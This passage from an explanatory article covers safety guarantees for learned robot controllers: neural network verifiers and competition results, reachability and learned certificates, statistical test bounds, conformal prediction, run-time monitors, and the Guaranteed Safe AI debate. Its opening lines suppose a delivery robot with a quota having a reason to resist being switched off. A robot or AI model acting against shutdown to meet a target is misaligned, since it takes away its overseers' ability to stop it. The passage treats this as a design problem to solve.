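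An aspiration doesn't remove every reason to resist shutdown either. If the delivery robot has to average 20 deliveries per shift, it can't meet that target when someone switches it off after five. The designers would have to count an interrupted shift as an acceptable outcome.

SatisfIA also requires people to write the decision algorithm themselves rather than let it emerge from training, which excludes the single trained network that controls the Go1. The delivery robot's developers could use the method to choose routes, with a map as the model, and control the legs with a learned policy. The guarantee would then depend on how accurately the map's probabilities describe what the legs and the people in the corridors will do.

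## What can be proved about a trained network

The corridor proof worked because it started from an exact rule for the next stride. Developers also have an exact rule for computing a frozen network's output, since they know all its weights. Whether the network can produce a particular output is therefore a mathematical question with a definite answer. Programs called verifiers try to find that answer without running the network on every possible input.

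### The verification problem

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a verification problem by a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of forbidden outputs $Y$. The network violates the requirement if

$$\exists\, x \in X \ \text{ such that } \ f(x) \in Y$$

In one example, a robot with a laser scanner has an obstacle directly ahead and chooses between moving forward, left and right. $X$ contains the scanner readings for that situation and all readings that differ from them by a limited amount of noise. $Y$ contains every output that ranks "forward" highest. A proof has to cover every reading in $X$, including those that a test of a million readings would miss.

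Checking a single decision does not cover how the robot got into the situation or what happens afterwards. A closed-loop check determines whether any run from a given set of starting states can reach a forbidden state, so it also needs a model of the robot's body and the building. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass the single-decision check at every step and still fail, because small errors build up over a long run.

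Verifiers also differ in what they guarantee. A sound verifier never declares a network safe when a violation exists, although it may stop without an answer. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. Some programs, such as SobolBox, are neither sound nor complete. SobolBox samples inputs and looks for the most extreme outputs near them, so it can miss a violation and wrongly declare the network safe.

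### Exact solving, bounds and splitting

Most verifiers work best on networks made of ReLU units, which compute $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once it is fixed which of the two every unit does, the whole network is a linear formula.

The controller that halved the robot's distance from the middle of the corridor can be written as a network with two ReLU units:

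$$u = 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(-x) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the middle in metres, positive to the right, and $u$ is the sideways correction. Suppose the developers want to know whether the network can output a correction of 0.6 metres or more while the robot is within 1 metre of the middle. An exact solver takes the limits on $x$, the two cases of each unit and the forbidden output, then looks for an $x$ that meets all these conditions. If $x$ is positive, $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0. If $x$ is negative, $u$ lies between 0 and 0.5. Neither case allows a correction of 0.6 metres, so the network cannot produce the forbidden output within 1 metre of the middle.

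Two units have at most four combinations of cases, and each additional unit can double that number. If the 896 hidden units of the Go1 policy were all ReLUs, there could be about $10^{270}$ combinations. Solvers can often, but not always, rule out huge numbers of them at once.

Bound propagation avoids checking the cases one by one. It starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's output. For the corridor network, both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1, so $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This takes hardly any time, and here it gives the exact range. In larger networks, the computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones. The network is safe if its computed output range excludes every forbidden output. If the range includes some, the network may be able to produce them, or the bounds may just be too loose.

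Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas:

1. Compute bounds on the output for the whole input set.
2. If the bounds exclude the forbidden outputs, this set is finished. If a trial input produces a forbidden output, stop and return it as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise split the set in two, either by halving the range of an input or by separating the two cases of a ReLU unit.
4. Repeat for each part until all parts are finished, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

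Smaller parts have tighter bounds, so the method usually makes progress. But the number of parts can grow very quickly. Halving the range of each of the Go1's 48 inputs once creates about 281 trillion parts.

### Why no method is fast on every network

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test problems that shows where the difficulty comes from. Each problem starts as a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", that must all hold. Edoardo Manino, who proposed the set, turns each puzzle into a network whose inputs lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

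A single ReLU unit can handle a clause. For "A or B or not C", the unit

$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - A - B - (1 - C)\big)$$

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network then shows whether every clause holds, and another excludes inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Finding an input with the forbidden output is the same as solving the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm is.

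Finding an input that violates the requirement is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Marzari and colleagues credit this result to Katz and others (2017). Developers may also want to know how many inputs violate the requirement, for example to judge whether a fault is worth fixing. Counting them is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such problem. Both results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check.

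Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it and seeing the violation. A result of "safe" is harder to check, so the developers have to trust the verifier.

### From one decision to ten strides

Interval bounds gave the exact range for one correction in the corridor. They fail badly when the developers use them to follow the robot over several strides, with

$$x' = x + u$$

Suppose the robot starts anywhere within 1 metre of the middle. Its true range of positions halves with each stride, so after ten strides the robot is within about 0.001 metres of the middle. Interval arithmetic adds the range of $x$, which is ±1, to the range of $u$, which is ±0.5, and gets ±1.5. This computed range includes a robot that starts 1 metre to the right and moves another half metre to the right, although the network always steers it back. The computed range grows by half with each stride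 and reaches about ±58 metres after ten.

Splitting at zero helps a little. For a robot on the right, $x$ is between 0 and 1 and $u$ is between −0.5 and 0, so the new range is −0.5 to 1. The left side gives −1 to 0.5. Together they still cover ±1, so the range stops growing but doesn't shrink. The missing information is that $u$ depends on $x$. On the right, $u$ is exactly $-0.5x$, so the verifier can simplify before it inserts any numbers:

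$$x' = x - 0.5x = 0.5x$$

This lies between 0 and 0.5. The left side works the same way, and the exact answer is back.

Modern verifiers can often keep much of this dependence without splitting, by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If $z$ lies between $a < 0$ and $b > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{b\,(z-a)}{b-a}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If the robot is within $r$ of the middle, these lines give

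$$x' \;\le\; \frac{r}{4} + \left(\frac{3}{4} - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right)x$$

A slope of 0 gives a largest possible value of $r$, so the range doesn't shrink, while a slope of 1 gives the exact value, $r/2$. The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent and adds splitting where the lines are still too loose.

| Method | Range after one stride | Range after ten strides |
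|---|---|---|
| True range | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| Plain intervals | ±1.5 | ±58 |
| Splitting at zero, then intervals | ±1 | ±1 |
| Splitting at zero and tracking $x$ | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| Straight lines, slope 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Straight lines, slope 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

Following a set of states forward like this is called reachability analysis. Here it also proves that a robot that starts within 1 metre of the middle will never leave that range, however many strides it takes, because one stride shrinks the range from ±1 to ±0.5. This still holds when disturbances have a fixed limit, but not when they follow a bell curve. If each stride adds an error of at most 3 centimetres, the range shrinks towards ±6 centimetres and stays there.

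### What verifiers can handle

Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on RL policies for four tasks: avoiding aircraft collisions, joining a formation in flight, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. The policies are plain ReLU networks that pick from a short list of actions, with four inputs in the pole task and eight in the landing task. The comparison covers only single decisions under sensor noise.

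Even at this size, finding all unsafe inputs takes a long time. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, an approximate method, found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and everything it marked was unsafe. A sampling method covered about the same share in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On the formation task, PREMAP covered only 78.7% and took 11 minutes.

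Such a map would help the delivery robot's developers see where to train further. They could not declare the rest of the inputs safe, because those inputs include the 9.2% of the unsafe region that the map misses. For that, they would need a method that marks every unsafe input as unsafe, even if it also marks some safe ones.

The annual verification competition gives a broader picture. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 problem sets in the regular track. In July 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets with 3,373 problems in total. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Its results on the sets most relevant to robots, and on one very large image classifier, were as follows:

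| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a flying robot | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Recognising objects from a moving camera | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
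| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first tried the older aircraft problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network was easier than the small transformers. Difficulty depends more on how large the input set is, how many units can switch between their two cases within it, and whether the network contains operations other than ReLUs. Some of the problems for the large classifier allow only a single pixel to change.

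Solving a problem means finding either a proof or a counterexample, so these figures don't show that the networks were safe. Of the 12 safety certificates, six held and six had violations. The scores also depend on which problems were included. The organisers of the transformer set removed problems that a simple method could settle and problems where an attack quickly found a violation.

### When the verifier is wrong

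Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one wrong or unsupported answer. α,β-CROWN returned one, on a problem set with hidden counterexamples designed to catch such errors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94. Act returned "safe" for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best tool settled 123. Nobody has confirmed the other 77, and Act gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets.

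Two developers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It had no wrong answers on a few thousand problems, but that doesn't show that the verifier is sound.

Rounding causes a subtler problem because many verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds at every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. Under the competition's rules, a counterexample scores full points if the network's output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, but such a near miss doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

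This happened in a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN returned 34 proofs and Vibecheck returned 17 counterexamples, so at least one problem must have received both a proof and a counterexample. Neither tool lost points. If the delivery robot's developers want a proof about the machine itself, they should ask for a margin much larger than any rounding error.

Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term remedy. Verifiers would have to output, with every verdict of "safe", a proof that a much simpler program could check. Developers would then have to trust only the checker.

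### Controllers in closed loop

Researchers have made less progress on verifying whole control loops. For each stride, the verifier has to bound the network's output and then the resulting motion, and any looseness in these bounds carries over to the next stride. Marzari and colleagues note that this kind of verification still has no standard benchmarks, although there is a separate friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the competition's category for neural networks that control physical systems.

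Requirements written in temporal logic take more work to verify. Manganaris and colleagues translate "keep visiting both offices" into an automaton with three states. To check this rule, a verifier has to pair each state of the robot and the building with each state of the automaton, which triples the number of cases. A complicated formula can make the combined system exponentially larger.

There is no agreed record for the largest robot controller verified in closed loop, and "largest" could refer to the network, the number of quantities that describe the robot's motion, or the length of the run. One strong candidate by the second measure is *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026). It covers object handling and quadrotors, with systems of up to 72 dimensions, and includes tests on real hardware. For comparison, the position and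 velocity of a quadruped's body and twelve joints make up 36 dimensions. The method uses Taylor models, which describe the reachable states by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. Like $0.5x$ in the corridor, the polynomial keeps track of how later states depend on earlier ones.

Its other new feature is differentiable bounds, which means a program can calculate how small changes to the network's weights would affect them. Developers can then train a network to have tight bounds, rather than train it first and hope that a verifier will work on it.

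*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for this type of analysis at controllers with hundreds of neurons, and calls direct verification of planners with millions of neurons intractable. The Go1's controller, with 896 hidden units, is near the top of that range, but the robot's legs and feet are much harder to model than the systems in most of these studies.

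### Certificates that a network learns

A certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, spares the developers from following the loop stride by stride. They can train a second network to act as this function $V$, usually in a cycle:

1. Sample states and train $V$ to be positive and to fall from each state to the next.
2. Search for states where it fails, for example by following the gradient towards larger violations.
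3. Add these states to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing more, ask a verifier to check every state in the region. If it returns a counterexample, go back to step 3.

Suppose another version of the robot overcorrects, so that $x' = -0.5x$ and it crosses the middle with each stride. Training produces a function that equals $x$ on the right and $3|x|$ on the left. If the training data contained only robots on the left, the function appears to work, since the value falls from 3 to 0.5 when a robot moves from −1 to 0.5. But when a robot moves from 1 to −0.5, the value rises from 1 to 1.5. The verifier returns $x = 1$ as a counterexample.

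With this state in the training data, the slope on the left might fall from 3 to 1.5. Starting from 1, the value then drops to 0.75, and starting from −1, it drops from 1.5 to 0.5. The function is a straight line on each side, so the same ratios apply everywhere and the final check succeeds. The robot was stable all along. The first certificate failed because the function was wrong, so a failed check alone doesn't show that a controller is unsafe.

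*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses an SMT solver for the final check, which decides whether a list of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. Here the conditions describe a violation, so the certificate is valid if the solver proves that they cannot all hold. The paper reports that learned functions establish larger stable regions than standard analytical ones, but leaves systems with many dimensions to future work.

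To prove that a robot stays within a safe set, a barrier certificate must accept only states that satisfy the safety constraint, and the robot must never move from an accepted state to a rejected one. The competition's certificate problems, which come from a toolkit called cersyve, combine the policy, the model of the robot's motion, the constraint and the certificate into a single network so that an ordinary verifier can check both conditions. The verifier must cover the entire bounded state space rather than a small region around one state, which is largely why these networks have at most six inputs.

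The stability problems in the competition concern a flying robot that moves in a vertical plane. The proposers replaced its equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which removed the sines and cosines that are difficult for verifiers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 requirements and found counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any. The proofs apply to the approximate motion, so they support conclusions about the real equations only if someone also bounds the network's approximation error.

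Each problem also covers only a ring of states where $V$ lies between two limits. The ring commonly excludes the equilibrium, because $V$ and its decrease both shrink to zero there and rounding errors can be larger than either. The developers may then be able to prove that the robot comes within a centimetre of its target, but not that it settles exactly there.

The cycle of training and checking can also go on forever. The second network may be unable to represent a valid certificate, or the final check may take too long. A certificate applies only to one set of weights, so if the delivery robot keeps learning in the building, each update to the policy requires a new check.

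### Memory, attention, cameras and contact

The largest successes above involve networks that respond only to their current input, consist mainly of ReLUs, and take in either a few numbers or a slightly altered image. These properties make proofs easier, but the network controlling a robot that works among people may have none of them.

A policy with memory takes its own hidden state as an extra input, so the developers have to specify which hidden states are possible. This depends on everything the robot could have experienced. Suppose one memory value records "the door was open" and another "the door was shut", and training has made the two always add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each value separately also checks memories in which both are 1. It may return a counterexample that no real history could produce, or fail to prove a requirement that holds. Marzari and colleagues explain that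 developers can divide the memory into a finite number of states, but this number can grow exponentially with the size of the memory. Even with a perfect test of which memories are possible, describing all the unsafe ones would still be #P-hard. A certificate also needs the memory as an input, which adds dimensions to the space the verifier has to search.

Transformers, the networks behind language models and most vision-language-action models, use an operation called attention to compare parts of their input and weight them accordingly. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then applies an exponential function. Fixing the case of every ReLU therefore doesn't make a transformer linear, and the straight lines that bound each operation fit less tightly. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component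 with a simpler one. Many robot transformers also read a history of variable length, so the number of inputs isn't fixed.

Cameras make it hard to define the input set. Developers can allow every pixel to change slightly, but this doesn't describe a camera that turns, a lamp that goes out or a person who walks into view. The moving-camera problems in the competition use images calculated from a detailed 3D scan of a room. The problems cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees, far less than a walking robot's camera moves between two images.

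Another approach puts a second network in front of the policy to generate the images. For the taxiing aircraft, this network turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings into a picture of the taxiway. The verifier then searches only four dimensions, and several tools solved all 60 problems. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so if it never produces a fuel truck, the proof doesn't cover how the policy responds to one.

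Contact with the ground mainly affects the model of the body. A set of possible robots can include some whose foot has just landed and others whose foot is still in the air, and the two groups move differently from then on. A robot with four feet that takes two strides per second has eight landings per second. If the timing of each landing is uncertain enough to split every set in two, there are 256 cases after one second and about $10^{24}$ after ten. The verifier can merge the cases into one larger set, but this discards the dependence that kept the bounds tight in the corridor. Replacing the equations with a smooth network, as for the flying robot, would give the largest errors at the landings, where velocities jump.

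*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* offers a way to use a large network without verifying it. The network proposes a path for a small tracking controller to follow, and the developers can verify the controller instead. Suppose they prove that the controller keeps the delivery robot within 20 centimetres of any path that respects certain limits on speed and turning. A simple geometric check can then reject every path that comes too close to a wall on the map, whichever network proposed it. On a wheeled robot, the controller might be simple enough for today's verifiers. On a quadruped, it has to control the legs, so the developers still have to solve the problem of contact.

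## Statistical evidence and the dispute over guarantees

The delivery robot's developers can't yet prove much about its legs, its camera and the people around it, but they can run it many times and count its failures. From that count they can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate, with a stated confidence. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, and it applies as long as the trials resemble the robot's later work.

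### What a clean test supports

Suppose the robot fails on each delivery with an unknown probability $p$, independently of all other deliveries. The chance that $n$ deliveries all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The developers look for the failure rate at which a clean test would still have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 deliveries without a failure, this upper bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of 300-delivery tests would have no failures. *Physical AI* (2026) gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. A bound at lower confidence requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies for a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, needs about 45 failure-free episodes to bound the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence.

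Failures make the test longer. To support a bound of 1% with 95% confidence, the developers need 299 deliveries if none fails, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. They also have to count every version they test. Suppose they retrain the robot after each failed test, but every version still fails on 1% of deliveries. Each version has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 deliveries without a failure, so the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 63%.

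Robot experiments are often much smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes one careful team that runs 50 hardware trials for each task, policy and condition, and 200 in simulation, without telling the evaluators which policy they are watching. That team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. By the formula above, the biped that walked on an oiled surface in all five of Dai and colleagues' trials could still fail 45% of the time. Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

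### Very rare failures

If the developers want to show that serious injuries occur at most once in 100 million hours, the same formula requires about 300 million hours without one. A thousand robots running day and night would take 34 years, or 54 years if a single injury occurred.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a million miles gives only 63% confidence in that bound, and 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention.

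Developers can establish low failure rates with less testing if they know something about how the robot works. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of redundant sensors. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss at most one person in 1,000, and they miss people independently, both miss the same person at most once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each sensor without a miss would support this, whereas testing the two together would take about three million. But if one person in 10,000 stands behind a pillar that hides them from both sensors, the pair misses at least one person in 10,000.

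Earlier evidence can also count. Suppose a proof or long experience makes the developers 90% sure that the robot never fails under certain conditions, and they assume that if it can fail, its failure rate is just above 1%. By Bayes' rule, 75 clean deliveries then bring the probability of a rate above 1% below 5%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes this approach for self-driving cars and notes that it can make the required mileage feasible if confidence is already fairly high. The developers would have to justify the 90%, because an unsupported figure would reduce the number of trials without other evidence to replace them.

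### When the bound stops applying

The formula assumes independent trials, but a robot's failures often come in groups. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions a car that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change.

Suppose the delivery robot makes its 300 test deliveries over ten days. Floors are wet on one day in 20, and on those days it falls on every delivery. Its long-run failure rate is 5%, but there is a 60% chance that all ten days are dry and it completes the test without a failure. If failures were independent, a robot with the same failure rate would pass only about twice in ten million tests. The developers have in effect made only ten observations, one per day, which support an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022) found that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely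 optimistic, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They derived more cautious bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about the assumption, and applied them to a safety system for a nuclear power plant.

Test results also apply only while the robot's surroundings stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Office workers could likewise come to expect the robot to stop for them. Suppose someone steps in front of it on one delivery in 1,000 during the test, and it bumps into them half the time. Its collision rate is 0.05%, and it will probably pass. If people later step in front of it on one delivery in 20, the rate rises to 2.5%, even though the robot hasn't changed.

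Retraining also voids the bound, because *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software. A robot that updated its network every night would need 300 new trials every morning. The developers could keep part of the old evidence if they could show that the new policy rarely acts differently from the old one, which small changes in the weights don't guarantee. If the two policies act identically on all but 0.5% of deliveries, a bound of 1% becomes 1.5%.

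### Conformal prediction

The robot could also keep track of how wrong its own predictions may be. Conformal prediction is a procedure that puts a statistical limit on the errors of any predictor, including a neural network. Suppose a network predicts where a person in the corridor will be one second later. The developers then take four steps:

1. They collect $n$ cases that the network has not trained on and measure the error in each.
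2. They choose a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ and compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. They sort the errors and take the $k$th smallest as a radius.
4. On the working robot, they treat the whole circle of that radius around each predicted position as occupied.

With 99 cases and a miss rate of 5%, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 metres, a circle with a radius of 0.4 metres has at least a 95% chance of containing the next person. This holds regardless of how the network works, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking and so has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

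The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A robot can break this assumption by acting on the prediction. If it keeps an extra 0.4 metres away from people, they may walk differently from the people in the recorded cases. The developers would then have to collect new cases with that margin in use.

The 95% is also an average over everyone in the corridor. If 4% of the people are running, the circles could contain 97% of the walkers but only 47% of the runners. The 95% also applies to one prediction at a time, so a three-minute delivery with one prediction per second would have about nine misses. To cover a whole delivery, the developers can record the largest error in each of 99 deliveries and rank those errors, which gives a larger radius. Very low miss rates still require a lot of data, with at least 999,999 cases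 needed for a rate of one in a million.

### Monitoring the robot while it works

A run-time monitor checks the robot while it works and hands control to a simpler backup controller when something looks wrong. One type compares sensor readings with the predictions of a model of the building and the robot. The developers can use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of normal deliveries trigger it. At 20 deliveries a day, that means up to one false alarm a day on average. Setting the threshold this way doesn't limit how many real failures the monitor misses. The developers would need a representative collection of failures to do that, and they have few examples.

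Another type checks whether the backup controller could still rescue the robot. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay that defends Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, describes it as a black-box simplex architecture. Here is how it could work for the delivery robot:

- The backup controller only brakes. From 1 metre per second, it stops the robot in half a second and 0.25 metres.
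- A person walking towards the robot at up to 1.5 metres per second covers another 0.75 metres in that time, so braking must begin at least 1 metre away.
- The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, during which the gap can shrink by 0.25 metres. It therefore switches to the backup as soon as the gap is below 1.25 metres.

The learned policy can output any action, and nobody has to verify its network. As with the shields described earlier, safety depends on the model and the sensors. For a quadruped, developers must also show that the robot can brake without falling.

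### What standards and law ask

Machine safety standards apply mainly to safety functions, such as a stop that triggers when someone comes too close. ISO 13849-1 grades these functions by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which must be below one in 10 million at the strictest level. Engineers calculate this probability from component failure rates, redundancy and self-tests, rather than by counting hours of operation without a failure. They also follow strict rules for writing the software. A learned policy fits this scheme badly because its failures come mostly from unfamiliar situations rather than broken parts.

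The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation mentions machine learning more directly. It requires an outside body to assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The control system of a machine with such behaviour must keep it within its defined task and movement space, record data about safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at any time. The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a safety system that keeps learning, but it is less clear whether it covers one with frozen weights.

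Manufacturers can avoid some of these difficulties by leaving safety functions to a conventional system, such as a certified laser scanner that stops the robot regardless of the learned policy's output. This is easier with wheeled robots than with quadrupeds, which may collapse onto the person the scanner was meant to protect if it cuts their power.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough for AI systems in safety-critical roles, because testers can overlook serious faults and the situations a system operates in change over time. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

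Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It should include every future effect that matters to safety and, where possible, err on the side of caution.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example as a maximum probability of injury per year. Ideally, society chooses these limits by collective deliberation.
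- A verifier produces a guarantee, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The verifier needs the world model because whether the robot hits anyone depends on how fast it stops and how fast people move. A closed-loop check needs a model of the robot's body and the building for the same reason.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the guarantee to be absolute. The strongest form is a proof that the specification holds for all inputs. A weaker one is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. When neither is possible, they accept an estimate of such a limit, provided the estimate becomes reliable as computing time increases.

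### Where the work stands in 2026

The main effort to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan relied on a gatekeeper, an AI system that checks proposed actions against a world model and a specification before they take effect. The University of Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for applications.

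The programme has since moved away from physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects on cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, can finish, but the planned second round of funding for them will not go ahead. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, explains that AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The programme ends in 2027, and its thesis mentions "robotics in human environments" only in a list of possible applications.

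Ammann cites a project by the US defence agency DARPA as evidence that verification can work in practice. Formally verified software components, including the core of an operating system, withstood prolonged attacks by security experts on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. This is strong evidence about software, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove how a helicopter or walking robot will behave.

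According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple, who launched the programme and is its technical adviser, now thinks the science needed to make advanced AI reliable is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He said the next best thing is to control and limit the damage.

### Whether harm can be defined

Critics object to several premises of the proposal, beginning with the specification. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Robin Young (2025) argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. A delivery robot can harm people without touching them, for instance by blocking a fire exit or delivering someone's medicine to the wrong room.

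*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that developers don't need a general definition, because they can specify which states a particular system must avoid in a particular place and treat performance separately. For the delivery robot, the rules might forbid moving faster than 0.3 metres per second within a metre of a person, or stopping in front of a fire exit. Such rules are exact enough for developers to prove that the robot follows them, and others can inspect them, unlike the preferences hidden in a network's weights.

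This answers the objection for each harm on the list. Nobody can prove that the list is complete, so the developers should claim only that the robot obeys these rules, not that it is safe. Young proposes physical limits that don't depend on the software, such as motors too weak to injure anyone, which make a robot safer whatever its network does.

### Whether the model can match the building

A proof applies to the world model, and the model may leave out something important. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom the essay quotes, gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that bugs in the code would not make its software fail, but nobody proved that it would land safely. Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to cover only rough approximations of it over short periods. He adds that a model needs detailed data about the starting conditions.

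Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a widely used software testing tool and likes formal verification, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. In his view, a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality, parts of which are unknown. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

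The essay replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that gives a temperature as "below 50 degrees" is correct at 20 degrees and at 49. If a model allows for everything that could really happen, a proof about it also holds in reality, even without complete data about the starting conditions. The delivery robot's model could allow for any floor friction between 0.2 and 1.1 and for people moving in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

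Such caution makes the robot less useful. If the developers allow for running people, the robot has to start braking much earlier, and in a crowded corridor it may never move. They also need evidence that the limits hold. The probability of a collision is at most

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \Pr(\text{model violated}) + \Pr(\text{collision and model holds})$$

A proof can reduce the last term to zero, but only observation can limit the term before it. The developers can study that term separately by filming how fast people walk in the building, which puts no one near a robot and yields far more cases than test deliveries would. However, people may behave differently around the robot.

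The essay adds that developers often don't need to model every detail. It cites the table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, which trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three extra springs was enough for the robot to beat most humans. This shows that simple models can support skilled behaviour, although a robot can miss a few balls and still win. The essay acknowledges that nobody had certified the approximation's error, and suggests a monitor that switches to a backup controller when real data deviate from the approximation.

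### People as part of the system

The two sides come closest to agreeing about human behaviour. The essay acknowledges that the approach works best where the science is solid and chaos doesn't dominate. It is less suitable where the result depends on individual people whose actions don't average out. An electricity grid serves so many households that their total demand is fairly predictable. The delivery robot usually meets one or two people at a time, so the approach suits it less well.

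The developers can still assume limits on what a person might do without predicting it. They can then prove that the robot will have stopped before anyone moving at up to 1.5 metres per second reaches it, although they can't prove that nobody will trip over it while it is standing still. A realistic guarantee would therefore be that the robot is never moving when someone touches it, provided that people's speed and the sensors' errors stay within stated limits.

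Dickson also objects to the word "guarantee". He thinks that supporters expect to prove failure rates of zero, and says that rough estimates would be a more reasonable aim. The essay calls this a false choice, because it is also possible to prove that a probability stays below 1%. This is a good answer mathematically, but a proved limit of 1% is still only a guess if the probabilities in the model are guesses.

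### Whether proofs can keep up

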